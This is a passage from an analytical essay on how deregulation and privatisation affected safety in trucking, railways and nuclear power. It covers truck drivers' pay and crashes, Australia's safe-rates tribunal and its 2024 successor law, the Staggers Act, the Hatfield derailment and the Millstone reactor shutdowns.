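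Deregulation left the limits on drivers' hours in place, but drivers can evade them by recording unpaid work as time off. Belzer estimated that a driver could drive the permitted 11 hours, work three more, and still appear to obey the law. In an American survey reported by Mooren and colleagues, 73% of drivers admitted breaking the limits, and those with low pay and tight schedules were more likely to do so. In another study they reviewed, the median working week was 65 hours, and one driver in ten worked 95 or more. Carriers must now install electronic devices that log driving time, but according to Ryley and Belzer's *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* (2024), drivers still find loopholes. Federal overtime law would make waiting time expensive for employers, but it exempts most long-distance drivers.

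Low pay also left carriers with less experienced drivers. Truckload carriers hired novices straight from driving school, and many came to accept replacing their whole workforce about once a year. Ryley and Belzer cite research suggesting that much of the higher pay before deregulation had been a return to skill and experience, so a carrier that cut pay would also have lost skilled drivers. In 1991 Congress's audit office found the highest accident rates among the financially weakest carriers, which it attributed partly to postponed truck maintenance and less able drivers. The Department of Transportation rejected the office's findings.

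### A large pay rise at J.B. Hunt

Until 1996 J.B. Hunt, one of the large truckload carriers, hired novices, trained them itself and paid them 23 to 25 cents a mile. On 30 September of that year it announced a policy that raised drivers' pay by 37% on average. It closed its training schools and began to hire experienced drivers at 37 or 38 cents a mile.

Faulkiner and Belzer used monthly records of 11,457 drivers from the thirteen months before the announcement and the thirteen months beginning in February 1997. They compared novices hired under the old policy with experienced drivers hired under the new one. For each month of employment, they estimated the chance that a driver still with the company would crash or leave.

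| In 2018 dollars | Novices, old policy | Experienced drivers, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Still employed after a year | 28% | 62% to 70% |
| Cost of hiring | $4,251 | $948 |
| Average cost of a crash | $8,653 | $4,581 |
| Expected value to the company over nine months | −$2,477 | $7,997 |

The novices' crash risk peaked in their third month, at about 15% for that month alone, and fell to the experienced drivers' level by about the tenth. The experienced drivers also covered about 1,000 more miles a month, so the gap in crashes per mile was wider than the gap per month. The company's crashes fell by nearly half in the first year after the pay rise.

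It is hard to tell how much of this was due to pay. Hunt also dismissed drivers with poor safety records, bought newer tractors, serviced them more often and guaranteed drivers time at home. There was no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 1997 could have contributed. The novices' safety record could have improved without anyone learning anything, because 60% of them had left by the eighth month and the worst drivers may have left first.

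Faulkiner and Belzer concluded that safety pays, because the experienced drivers were worth about $10,500 more to the company than the novices. That figure assumes that both groups earned the company 12 cents a mile, although the novices' wages were some 13 cents lower. Allowing for the difference reduced the advantage to $2,783. Part of the advantage also came from no longer training beginners, which a single company can leave to its competitors but the industry as a whole cannot avoid.

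### What a 10% rise in pay is worth

Estimates of how crashes vary with pay across many drivers and companies all agree in direction but differ greatly in size.

| Sample | Crashes associated with 10% higher pay |
|---|---|
| 102 non-union truckload carriers | 9.2% fewer |
| J.B. Hunt drivers, in several analyses | 6% to 34% fewer |
| 87,802 carriers operating within one state | 2% fewer |

The first estimate covers total compensation, including insurance, bonuses and pay for waiting. The mileage rate explained about half of it. The Hunt estimates come from the same company's records but measure different things, such as pay when hired or a later raise. Belzer gave a figure of 40% for what appears to be the same carrier when he reviewed a 2016 article in The Conversation, so even one researcher's accounts of the evidence vary widely.

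Ryley and Belzer produced the third estimate. They had no data on what individual carriers paid, so they divided the median income of truck drivers in each area by the median household income of the county. They then related this ratio to the crashes of carriers based there from January 2021 to January 2023:

log(expected crashes) = −0.296 × income ratio + other factors

The other factors included mileage, fleet size, state and safety violations. A ratio one standard deviation (0.142) higher was associated with about 4% fewer crashes. Across the sample, that would be about 715 fewer crashes and 21 fewer deaths.

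How drivers are paid may matter as much as how much they are paid. In a 1997 survey of 573 American drivers, those paid by the hour were 10.2% less likely to have crashed. An extra 10 cents a mile, about a third more pay, was associated with only a 1.76% lower probability of a crash. Mooren and colleagues found a similar pattern in Australia, where drivers whose pay depended on output were two to three times as likely to use stimulants. In a later survey, nearly 90% of Australian drivers had to wait to load or unload, and only a quarter were paid for it. However, almost all of these studies surveyed drivers only once, and people willing to drive while exhausted may choose jobs that reward it.

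### Better pay or better drivers

Higher pay might make a carrier's drivers safer, by easing the pressure on them and giving them a job worth keeping. It might also attract drivers who were already safer. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety in the United States, urged caution in 2007 partly because researchers could not separate these effects. Belzer acknowledged the same difficulty in 2012.

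Analyses of the Hunt records have produced conflicting results. Belzer reports that drivers with 10% higher pay rates had a 34% lower risk of crashing, while a 10% raise reduced the risk by only 6%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from which drivers the company employed. But Faulkiner and Belzer describe a model of the same company's crashes in which starting pay had no reliable effect, while each 1% pay increase after hiring reduced the risk by 1.33%.

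Whether this objection weakens the case for higher pay depends on where the safer drivers come from. If a carrier hires them from a competitor, the competitor must replace them and the roads are no safer. If higher pay keeps good drivers in trucking or draws careful people from other work, the roads become safer even though no individual drives differently. Ryley and Belzer's ratio comes closest to testing this because it compares trucking pay with other local incomes, and it produced the smallest estimate.

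That estimate has problems too. The ratio can be high because local households are poor, and poorer counties may have emptier roads. But the model holds violations of the hours rules constant, which removes some of the benefit if better pay leads drivers to obey those rules. Companies that haul their own goods in their own trucks had far fewer crashes, although they tend to pay less. Their routes are more regular and their drivers get home more often, so rest may explain some of what other studies attribute to pay.

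### Crash rates over the long run

National figures do not clearly show that falling pay made trucks much more dangerous. Truck crashes increased sharply just after 1980, but the industry was also growing. The rate of fatal truck and bus crashes per mile then generally fell until 2009. In a study of 1973 to 2001, reviewed by Mooren and colleagues, Savage found no relationship between deregulation and injuries to truck drivers. His result covers only truck drivers, but about 4,800 of the 5,600 people killed in large-truck crashes in 2018 were not truck drivers.

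If the 9.2% estimate applied to the 30% fall in earnings, the fall would have raised 1995 crash rates by roughly 28%. Ryley and Belzer's estimate implies an increase of about 6%. Spread over eighteen years, a 28% increase would slow the yearly decline in crash rates by about 1.4 percentage points, while the effect of a 6% increase would be too small to notice. The falling crash rate is therefore good evidence that deregulation did not cause a safety disaster, but weak evidence against a modest effect.

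Deaths in truck and bus crashes rose 28% between 2009 and 2016. This increase is weak evidence of how pay affects safety, because 2009 was a recession year when little freight was moving.

### Australia's tribunal

Australia tried to turn the research on driver pay into law. In 2008 Quinlan and Wright reported to the National Transport Commission, a government advisory body, that road freight was in "severe crisis" and that low pay encouraged dangerous driving. They recommended legally binding "safe rates" for both employees and owner-drivers, who own their trucks and work as contractors. Parliament then created the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal, which began work on 1 July 2012 and could set minimum pay and freight rates.

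The Labor government that set up the tribunal lost the 2013 election. The new government, which had promised to cut red tape, appointed Deighton-Smith, a consultant in regulatory analysis, to review the system. He later described his findings in *Assessing the Impacts of the Road Safety Remuneration System in Australia* (2019). Quinlan and Wright had said that deaths in crashes involving articulated trucks had not changed significantly since the early 1990s. There were 181 in 1992 and 182 in 2007, but Deighton-Smith showed that 1992 had unusually few deaths and that the longer trend was downward. Over 24 years, the death rate per kilometre fell 76% for articulated trucks and 70% for all vehicles.

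He also thought the evidence linking pay to crashes was weak. Of the three papers most often cited, one found a strong effect and one a weak effect. The third found that crashes fell as pay rose to a certain level, then increased as pay rose further, which its researchers did not explain. In April 2014 he recommended that the tribunal lose its power to set prices. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which carried out a second review, recommended abolishing the tribunal, although it expected the tribunal's orders to reduce crashes.

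In December 2015, before the government had acted on either review, the tribunal published an order setting minimum payments for a wide range of owner-drivers from 4 April 2016. Owner-drivers, the people it was meant to help, asked the courts to stop it and organised protests. Newspapers reported that clients were cancelling contracts that did not meet the new rates. The government released the two reviews on 1 April, announced a month of consultation and abandoned it after little more than a week. Repeal took effect on 21 April 2016.

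Quinlan defended the research in The Conversation that month, saying the evidence for a link between pay and safety was persuasive, and Belzer reviewed his article favourably. Ryley and Belzer later accused the government of hiring consultants to find fault with the law, and blamed its repeal for more insolvencies and more deaths in truck crashes. Nobody in this dispute was neutral. Quinlan had written the report that led to the tribunal, and Deighton-Smith was defending his own review. The claim about deaths is hard to accept because the payment order was in force for at most seventeen days, and its repeal could not have removed a benefit that had barely begun.

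### Who bore the cost of the pay floor

The 2016 order made owner-drivers more expensive to hire without changing the cost of hiring other drivers. Employees already had a legal minimum wage, and the order was designed to give contractors an equivalent one, so its supporters could say it closed a gap that let clients avoid the minimum. But about 20% of contractor drivers reported incomes below that minimum, and some of them probably won work by charging less. A client could respond by paying them more or by moving the work to a company with employees. Drivers who lost contracts were harmed immediately, while any reduction in crashes would have come later and mostly benefited strangers.

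Setting the right rate was also difficult. Deighton-Smith compared guideline rates published by two Australian states and the Transport Workers' Union and found that they differed widely for nearly identical trucks and jobs. A rate that was too low would change nothing, but raising it too far would put safe drivers out of business.

An effect of the order on deaths would have taken years to detect. With about 180 deaths a year, chance alone typically makes one year's count differ from another's by about 19. The 9.2% estimate implies that a floor raising every driver's pay by 10% would have led to 17 fewer deaths a year. Detecting that reliably would take about five years of data before the order and five after it, even with no other changes on the roads. At Ryley and Belzer's 2%, it would take about a century of data on each side.

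The only long trial of minimum pay is an older scheme in New South Wales, which had regulated owner-drivers' rates for decades. Deighton-Smith found that trucks there were no safer than the national average, and the state's own tribunal could not show him any improvement in safety. Because New South Wales is a large part of the national average, this comparison would not reveal a small effect, but it is evidence against a large one.

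South Korea also tried safe rates, under a 2018 law that covered container and bulk cement haulage, about 6% of its commercial freight vehicles. The law was due to expire at the end of 2022, and a new conservative government blocked its extension. Both schemes ended because elections brought sceptical governments to power, and neither had covered enough traffic for long enough to convince those governments that it worked.

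### The law of 2024

Australia's next Labor government gave similar powers to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, from August 2024. The Commission can set minimum standards for owner-drivers and for people who work through digital platforms. It can also issue a "contractual chain order", which binds every business in a chain of haulage contracts, including the client at the top. It must normally publish a draft and wait twelve months before such an order takes effect, or six if the matter is urgent. The old tribunal had given owner-drivers about four months' notice.

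A fuel crisis led to the first order under these powers. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026, the wholesale price of diesel in Australia rose from A$1.65 to A$3.11 a litre in four weeks (Fair Work Commission, *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia*, 2026). Parliament quickly allowed the Commission to shorten the notice period in an emergency. The Transport Workers' Union and an employers' organisation jointly applied for an order on 2 April, and it took effect on 21 April, ten years to the day after the old tribunal was abolished.

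The order required businesses in a chain to review haulage rates regularly and raise them to cover the extra cost of fuel. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Commission found that owner-drivers and small fleets often lacked the bargaining power to pass this cost on. The industry's main objection, which the Australian Trucking Association made in *Fair Work Commission issues mandatory fuel cost recovery order*, was that clients should not have to check what their contractors paid owner-drivers. The Commission kept this duty but exempted small businesses outside the transport industry.

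The order's obligations ended in June, when the average diesel price fell below A$2 a litre, according to FairWorkMate's *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia* (2026), a summary of a later ruling. The Commission then agreed to examine how the order had worked between April and June.

A second measure, which took effect on 17 August 2026, gave about 250,000 app-based delivery workers a minimum hourly rate above the national minimum wage and required the platforms to insure them against accidents while they work, as The Straits Times' *Australia sets 'world-leading' minimum pay and insurance rules for gig delivery workers* (2026) reported. Uber Eats and DoorDash welcomed the rules, whereas owner-drivers had revolted in 2016. Neither measure sets a general minimum rate for hauling freight, and neither has been in force long enough for any effect to appear in crash figures.

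Freight drivers were still pressing for better pay after both measures had taken effect. The Transport Workers' Union's *Largest Ever Road Transport Strikes for a Fair Future* announced a 24-hour strike by thousands of workers on 10 September and said that many companies paid 10% to 30% less than others. The union also demanded a say over automation, since a minimum rate for drivers would not stop a driverless truck from undercutting them.

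## Railways deregulated in America and privatised in Britain

While competition was lowering truck drivers' pay in the 1980s, the American railways that competed with trucks were becoming safer. They had lost much of their safety margin under government price controls and rebuilt it after Congress removed most of the controls in 1980. In the 1990s, Britain broke up and sold its state railway. The accident rate kept falling, but in 2000 a rail with known cracks broke under an express train near Hatfield, killing four people.

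### Why American railways let their track decay

American railways had been losing business to cheaper rivals for decades. Trucks and barges used highways and waterways that governments built and maintained, while railways paid for their own track. The railways' share of freight between cities fell from about 75% in 1929 to 38% in 1980, according to *Railroad Regulation* (1990), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

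Price controls kept the railways from responding. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, explains that they had to publish standard prices, could not make private deals with customers, and had to serve anyone who would pay. A railway could not offer a factory a discount to win its freight back from a trucking company. Getting permission to close a line could take years, so railways kept running rural branches that had lost most of their traffic. The largest railways earned only about 2.5% a year on their investment in the 1970s, and 11 of the 36 lost money in 1976. Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, had gone bankrupt in 1970.

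By June 1976 American railways had postponed more than $4 billion of maintenance and investment. Americans for Tax Reform (2025), a lobby group that favours deregulation, reports that 50,000 miles of track were under severe speed restrictions and that some trains derailed while standing still. In 1978 the Secretary of Transportation warned that within ten years the industry would lack the resources to operate safely, according to the National Academies' *Study Background, Charge, and Approach*.

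Accidents had been increasing since the mid-1960s. Railways were running heavier freight cars on neglected track, and derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. After several tank cars ruptured in 1969, with disastrous results for people living nearby, Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) broad power to make safety rules. The FRA sorted track into six classes and set a maximum speed for each. The rules set a minimum standard, but a railway without money for repairs could comply by running its trains more slowly. The rate of accidents caused by track defects rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, after the rules had taken effect.

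### What the Staggers Act changed

In the *Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, Congress predicted that railways would be $16 billion to $20 billion short of capital by 1985. The Act let them set most of their own prices, sign confidential contracts with customers and drop loss-making lines more quickly. Regulators kept control of prices where customers had no real alternative to rail.

Rail prices fell by about 22% after inflation between 1980 and 1987, but the railways cut their costs faster than their revenue fell. They shed almost half their workforce, from 458,000 employees in 1980 to 236,000 in 1988. Their average return on investment in the 1980s was 4.9%, still below that of trucking companies.

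The railways' capital spending on track and structures rose from $960 million in 1980 to $3.6 billion in 1985. A change in accounting rules in 1983 makes the two figures hard to compare, but Savage also found a considerable increase in capital spending per mile of track from 1982. Accidents caused by track defects fell by almost 60% between 1982 and 1987, and by the early 2000s the rate of collisions and derailments was a quarter of its 1978 peak.

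Better track explains only part of this improvement. Railways also did less switching, the sorting of freight cars in yards, where Savage says 70% of collisions and 60% of derailments happen. Switching fell from 30% of train miles in the mid-1970s to about 11%. If the risk per mile had stayed the same in yards and on the main line, this change alone would have cut the overall accident rate by a quarter to a half. The range is wide because Savage does not say which years his proportions describe.

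### Money or inspectors

Railways and their regulators disagreed about why track had improved. The railways credited their higher profits, while FRA officials told Congress in 1995 that profits had merely enabled the railways to do what inspectors were already asking of them. Savage found some support for the officials, because federal track inspections increased sharply after 1978, just as the accident rate began to fall, whereas capital spending did not start rising quickly until 1982. Inspections and spending then rose together until the mid-1990s, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

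A later Mercatus Center study, *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, attributes about 89% of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act. It measures safety regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules. This count reflects how many rules there were but not how often inspectors examined the track, so the study cannot settle the dispute. Improving safety probably required both profits and inspections, because a bankrupt company could do little about an order to replace a rail, and a profitable one might have spent the money elsewhere if nobody had been checking.

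The best evidence that the railways' finances mattered comes from injuries to their workers. Savage's *Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, the study that found no effect on truck drivers' injuries, also found that rail safety worsened before deregulation and improved notably once the railways were making money again. The study compared transport workers with people doing similar jobs in manufacturing, so a general improvement in American workplaces would not account for the railways' gains.

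However, Savage cites an estimate that deregulating both railways and trucking moved some freight onto the roads, causing between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year. Higher profits also did not make every railway replace worn rails in time. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) counted nearly 15,000 main-line accidents blamed on track defects over 45 years, with 44 deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended limits on rail wear in the 1980s, but the FRA never adopted them. The Board found that such limits would have required the railway BNSF to replace the rail involved in a fatal Amtrak derailment in Montana. Most research on deregulation predates the leaner operations and automated track inspection that large railways have adopted since 2017.

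### How Britain divided its railway

British Rail, the state railway, ran the trains and the track until 1994. The government then split it into about 100 organisations and sold them over the next few years. Railtrack received the track and signals and became a private company in May 1996. Other companies competed for franchises to run passenger trains and leased the trains from a third group of firms. Railtrack hired contractors to inspect and maintain the track. Near Hatfield the contractor was part of the construction group Balfour Beatty.

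After privatisation, contracts governed relations that British Rail had managed internally. Railtrack had to compensate train operators when faults in its track delayed their trains. This encouraged it to keep the track in good order, but also discouraged it from closing a line for repairs or slowing trains over a damaged rail. Railtrack had to pay for those precautions immediately, whereas a cracked rail cost it nothing until the rail broke. Competition from a cheaper rival did not cause this change, so Britain's experience is evidence of how commercial pressure and divided responsibility affect safety, not of how a cost shock does.

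The government did strengthen safety regulation. The Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff for most of the 1980s, 71 by March 1994 and 108 by March 2000, according to the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010). The FAA, by contrast, had shrunk as American airlines multiplied. But until 2000 the British inspectors left Railtrack to approve the safety plans of the train operators, which were its customers.

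Railtrack also lost much of its ability to carry out checks. Kemp writes in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that the company had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors. One Railtrack manager told investigators that he could not follow technical discussions about the track. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

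### The Hatfield derailment

The rail that broke was on a curve at Welham Green, south of Hatfield, on the main line from London to Leeds. It had rolling contact fatigue, in which the repeated pressure of passing wheels starts small cracks that grow until the rail breaks. British Rail's researchers had studied the problem in the 1970s.

Accounts differ on when Railtrack learned that this rail was damaged. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* says the defects were spotted 11 months before the accident. An industry inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known of cracks for two years, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*. A leaked draft from the industry's safety body, described by the World Socialist Web Site (2001), said that ultrasonic tests had revealed serious fatigue and that the track had been proposed for replacement within six months.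 A letter in December 1999 also warned that Railtrack's standard for the line did not guard against this kind of cracking.

Railtrack had scheduled the rail's replacement, but for a date months after the accident, according to *Remembering Hatfield*, an article by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB. Until the accident, express trains continued to take the curve at 115 miles an hour.

On 17 October 2000, the outer rail broke into fragments beneath a London to Leeds express. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the rest of the train derailed and travelled about another kilometre. The buffet car hit the structures that carried the overhead wires and lost its roof. Four people died, all of them in that car, and more than 70 others were injured.

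The official investigation blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. Kemp argues that the more basic fault was the division of responsibility between companies. The cracking depended on the design of the trains, their speed, the shape of the rail and how often crews ground its surface, and different companies decided these things separately. Like the people who ran the Zeebrugge ferry, each company managed its own part and could not see the whole. British Rail's chairman had been accountable for the safety of the whole railway, but after privatisation no single company was. The track also needed much more maintenance than the budget agreed with Balfour Beatty allowed.

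Kemp puts only part of the blame on privatisation. He says British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well and had not asked the designers of these trains to consider this kind of fatigue.

In 2003 prosecutors charged five managers, Balfour Beatty's maintenance company and Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack, with manslaughter and breaches of safety law. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to the safety charges in July 2005, and in September the jury convicted Network Rail of breaking safety law. The court fined Network Rail £3.5 million, according to an online encyclopedia article, *Hatfield rail crash*. Railtrack's shareholders had suffered a much larger penalty when the company collapsed into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, but the prospect of losing the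 business had not been enough to get the rail replaced.

### Comparing accidents with the earlier trend

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested whether accidents became more frequent after privatisation. He fitted a trend to British Rail's record from 1967 to 1993 and extended it to 2003:

expected accidents in a year = train-kilometres × *a* × exp(*b* × year)

Here *a* sets the overall level of risk and *b* the yearly rate of change. The rate of fatal collisions and derailments had been falling by about 5% a year. Extending this trend gives an estimate of how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had survived and kept improving at the same pace.

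| Accidents after privatisation, to 2003 | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 39.6 | 59 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people hit by trains | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

Every type of accident was less frequent than the trend predicted. Only deaths in train collisions and derailments were higher than predicted, and one accident accounts for the excess. A collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in October 1999 after a train passed a red signal. Evans saw no reason to attribute the severity of that crash to privatisation, since British Rail would have used the same types of train. British Rail had also had disasters on this scale, at Hither Green in 1967 and Clapham Junction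 in 1988. With so few large accidents, an excess of 19 deaths could easily be due to chance.

The same uncertainty weakens the favourable result for fatal train accidents. Both the count of nine and the extended trend are imprecise, and by a rough calculation from their standard errors, the true rate could have been anywhere from a third to about twice the expected rate. The evidence is much stronger for accidents to individuals and for significant train accidents, where the shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. But most accidents to individuals have little to do with track condition, and the figures for significant accidents include underground railways that were not part of the sale.

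The test also cannot isolate Railtrack's performance. The rate of fatal train accidents was close to the trend in 1994–98 and below it in 1999–2003, but some of that later improvement may reflect the response to Hatfield, when the industry slowed trains and replaced rails. New equipment that stops trains at red signals also helped towards the end of the period, and Evans does not link it to privatisation.

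### How both findings can be true

Critics of privatisation relied on detailed histories of particular accidents. The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that neither Ladbroke Grove nor Hatfield would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepted that this was plausible but pointed out that a full comparison would also include any accidents that privatisation prevented, and nobody can write the history of those.

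Suppose British Rail would have had 11 fatal train accidents in the decade, and the new structure prevented three of them but caused another. The total would fall to nine even though the structure had caused an accident. Evans's figures are therefore compatible with Kemp's explanation of Hatfield. They are strong evidence against a general collapse in safety, but they do not rule out that the arrangements for maintaining track caused an accident.

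Neglected track is also slow to show up in accident counts, because rails last for decades. *Are Britain’s railways costing too much?* (Smith, 2004) notes that much of the network's track dated from the 1970s and was due for renewal, and that critics accused both British Rail and Railtrack of investing too little. Railtrack received no money for extra renewals when it was created. A railway that invests too little may stay safe for a while because of earlier spending, like the failing airlines that Savage described.

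Critics also pointed to the 2002 derailment at Potters Bar, on the line out of King's Cross. Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005) reported that investigators could not establish a single cause but thought the most likely was poor maintenance of a set of points.

### Evidence from other countries

The OECD review looked for studies of how railway reform had affected safety in Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Britain. Only the United States, Japan and Britain had accident records consistent enough to test, and in all three the studies found no evidence that reform had made railways less safe. In Japan, where the government broke up and privatised the national railway in 1987, there were 331 train accidents over the next twenty years, compared with 452 expected from the earlier trend, but the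 difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out the very safe high-speed lines did not change the conclusion.

This international evidence is weaker than it looks because much of it comes from Evans, who wrote the OECD review and the British and Japanese studies. The review cites two wider surveys of research. Elvik's covered 25 studies of transport deregulation, of which two concerned railways, one by Savage and one by Evans. Egan and colleagues searched more than 13,000 titles on privatisation in all industries and found 11 usable studies, of which only Evans's concerned railways. They found no robust link between privatisation and injuries, but the most reliable study found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that cut jobs.

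Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, said that his results were strong evidence against the view that privatisation had made British railways less safe, but he did not claim that it had made them safer.

Interviews and case studies revealed problems that did not appear in the accident totals. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) examined American railways and airlines, among other industries, to see what electricity companies might expect. It concluded that a deregulated industry could have a reasonable safety record, but found harmful effects in every industry it studied, notably from financial pressure, mergers, contractors and staff cuts.

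### The cost of restoring the margin

Two days after the Hatfield derailment, Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on its main lines, Railway Gazette reported. Railtrack feared that the same cracks might be present across the network, but it did not know which rails were dangerous, so it had to treat many of them as dangerous. Many more restrictions followed, and replacing suspect rails took more than two years.

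Smith found that the railway's total yearly costs rose by £2.9 billion, or 47%, after inflation between 1999/2000 and 2001/02, from roughly £6 billion to £9 billion. Costs had not risen comparably since his records began in 1963, even in the 1970s, when the railway was also renewing a lot of track. Train operators accounted for 42% of the increase, and track and other infrastructure for the rest, about £1.7 billion a year. Smith thought an excessive focus on safety might explain part of the increase. Network Rail, which had an interest in the findings, funded his research.

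The extra infrastructure spending was very poor value if measured only by deaths prevented. British Rail's trend implied about four deaths a year in train collisions and derailments, so preventing all of them would still have cost more than £400 million for each life saved. But some of the money paid for renewals that earlier managers had postponed, and some made the network more reliable. According to Kemp, Network Rail went on to replace and grind rails more intensively than either of its predecessors, which required a 200% increase in public subsidy.

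American railways had rebuilt their track over several years, while prices fell and customers' payments covered the cost. Britain rebuilt its track in a hurry, on a busy passenger network and largely at taxpayers' expense. RSSB says the railway took many years to win back passengers' confidence.

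## Nuclear power stations under competition

A nuclear power station earns money only while its reactors run, and a safety regulator can order them to stop. Neglect can therefore cost the owner a lot of money long before anyone is hurt, whereas a cracked rail cost Railtrack nothing until it broke. But much of a station's safety margin consists of emergency equipment and specialist staff that add nothing to a normal day's output. Competition has tended to improve the parts of a station that keep it running and to put pressure on this equipment and staff.

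For decades, state commissions set American power companies' prices to cover their costs and give them a return on their investment, so the companies did not compete on price. Britain began to open its electricity market to competition around 1990, and many American states followed later in the decade. Companies saw the change coming years ahead, and some cut costs before it arrived.

### Northeast Utilities and the Millstone reactors

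Northeast Utilities generated and distributed electricity in southern New England. It had three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast, and owned 49% of a fourth, Connecticut Yankee. In the mid-1980s it set out to become the region's lowest-cost supplier, a strategy then fashionable among management consultants, according to MacAvoy and Rosenthal's *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (2001). Its nuclear stations were expensive, so it limited spending on operating and maintaining them.

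Employees, regulators and the public resisted the cuts for a decade. Over those years the company's earnings, share price and executive pay rose, while breakdowns at its reactors grew more serious and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took more action against it.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC put all three Millstone reactors on its watch list in January 1996. Unit 2 shut down in February because of a problem with its sump screens, which filter the water that emergency pumps would recirculate through the reactor after a large leak. Unit 3 followed in March because of a fault in a valve that helps seal the containment building in an accident. Neither part is needed in normal operation, so a company could neglect both without losing output. In July the NRC ruled that Millstone could not restart without the commission's permission. No other American station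 was under that restriction at the time.

At units 2 and 3, 300 people per reactor spent two years making the equipment match its design records, and the work cost more than $500 million. Northeast decided that unit 1 was not worth restarting. Connecticut Yankee also closed for good, because its owners did not want to spend over $100 million repairing a station whose power cost 20% to 50% more than they would pay elsewhere (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Connecticut Yankee Nuclear Plant to Close* (1997)). Northeast later broke up its generating business and auctioned it.

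Regulators stopped these reactors before any major accident, so the case does not show how likely one was. In 1996, a member of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council who had been chief engineer of a nuclear submarine told the council that Millstone's position was like failing a naval reactor inspection, which means that standards are no longer acceptable but not necessarily that the public is in danger.

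### Executive pay and the dispute over causes

A long shutdown could destroy the value of Northeast's shares, yet its managers did not change course as that risk grew. MacAvoy and Rosenthal conclude that this served the managers' interests, particularly between 1992 and 1996, but not the shareholders', and that the board did not restrain them. Their later book, *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, examines whether tying pay to cost control led the company to take too much risk. Richard Bower, a finance professor who endorsed the book, said that the executives' short-term pay incentives were based on income, and that the shareholders suffered while the executives did not.

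This problem differs from the limited-liability problem, in which the owners themselves have too little to lose. The invented firm from the first section illustrates it. Before the price fell, its owners rejected a safety cut that would have saved $4 million a year, because it would have raised the yearly chance of an accident by two percentage points and an accident would have cost them $220 million. For a manager who receives 1% of the yearly profit, the same cut raises the profit from $8 million to $12 million and the bonus from $80,000 to $120,000. The manager gains from the cut unless an accident would cost him or her personally more than $2 million.

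The managers who repaired Millstone disputed that cost cutting had caused its decline. Bruce Kenyon, whom Northeast hired in 1996 to run its nuclear business, told Nuclear Engineering International that the business's resources "were not out of line with the rest of industry", though it used them inefficiently. He blamed poor leadership, low standards, and unfinished work. Marty Bowling, an executive on loan from Virginia Power who led the repair of unit 2, also called ineffective leadership the root cause.

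Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997) attributed the Millstone shutdowns to senior managers' cost cutting and their arrogant treatment of a highly skilled workforce. It also believed that the company's system for checking the quality of its work had failed because senior managers did not support it, and that the NRC was partly responsible for letting these conditions last for years. The council relied on an NRC team's report on Millstone's culture, public comments and allegations from whistleblowers.

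Kenyon's point about resources is the best evidence against MacAvoy and Rosenthal's account, but it compares levels of spending, not changes in spending. Northeast had once been among the industry's leading operators, so it could have cut its spending sharply and still ended up near the industry average, with a backlog that average spending would not cover. Kenyon also had some interest in saying that better management could solve the problem. MacAvoy and Rosenthal studied a single company that had already failed, so their case cannot show how many utilities cut costs as much without trouble. Poor leadership and tight budgets may also be hard to separate, since the same managers set the budgets and ignored the complaints.

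### Performance payments and the policy of 1991

Before Millstone closed, the NRC had considered whether financial rewards could tempt a company to run an unsafe reactor. Many state commissions had begun paying power companies more when their reactors ran well and less when they ran badly. By the end of 1990, such schemes covered sixty reactors in sixteen states (Davis and Wolfram 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*).

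In *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), the NRC objected to two features of some incentive schemes, one of which was a sharp threshold between reward and penalty. For example, a scheme might pay $10 million if a reactor produces at least 70% of its maximum output over the year. In December the company expects to reach 70.3%, but a valve needs a repair that would stop the reactor for two days. Two days are about 0.55% of a year, so the repair would bring the figure below 70% and cost the company the whole $10 million. If the scheme instead paid $1 million for each percentage point, the repair would reduce the payment by about $550,000.

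The NRC also objected to short measuring periods. A company judged over a few months gains by postponing maintenance, but a period of three or four years will probably include the resulting breakdown. The NRC therefore preferred long rolling averages and a broad middle range of performance that brought neither reward nor penalty. It also opposed payments based on its own inspection scores, because companies might then try to raise their scores instead of fixing the underlying faults.

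The NRC thought existing schemes had little influence on safety, and most of the state commissions that commented agreed. Some schemes already avoided both features. New York used a sliding scale, and California had agreed in 1988 to pay the Diablo Canyon station a fixed price per unit of electricity for 28 years, which left its owner to bear the cost of any breakdown. The station's output then rose substantially.

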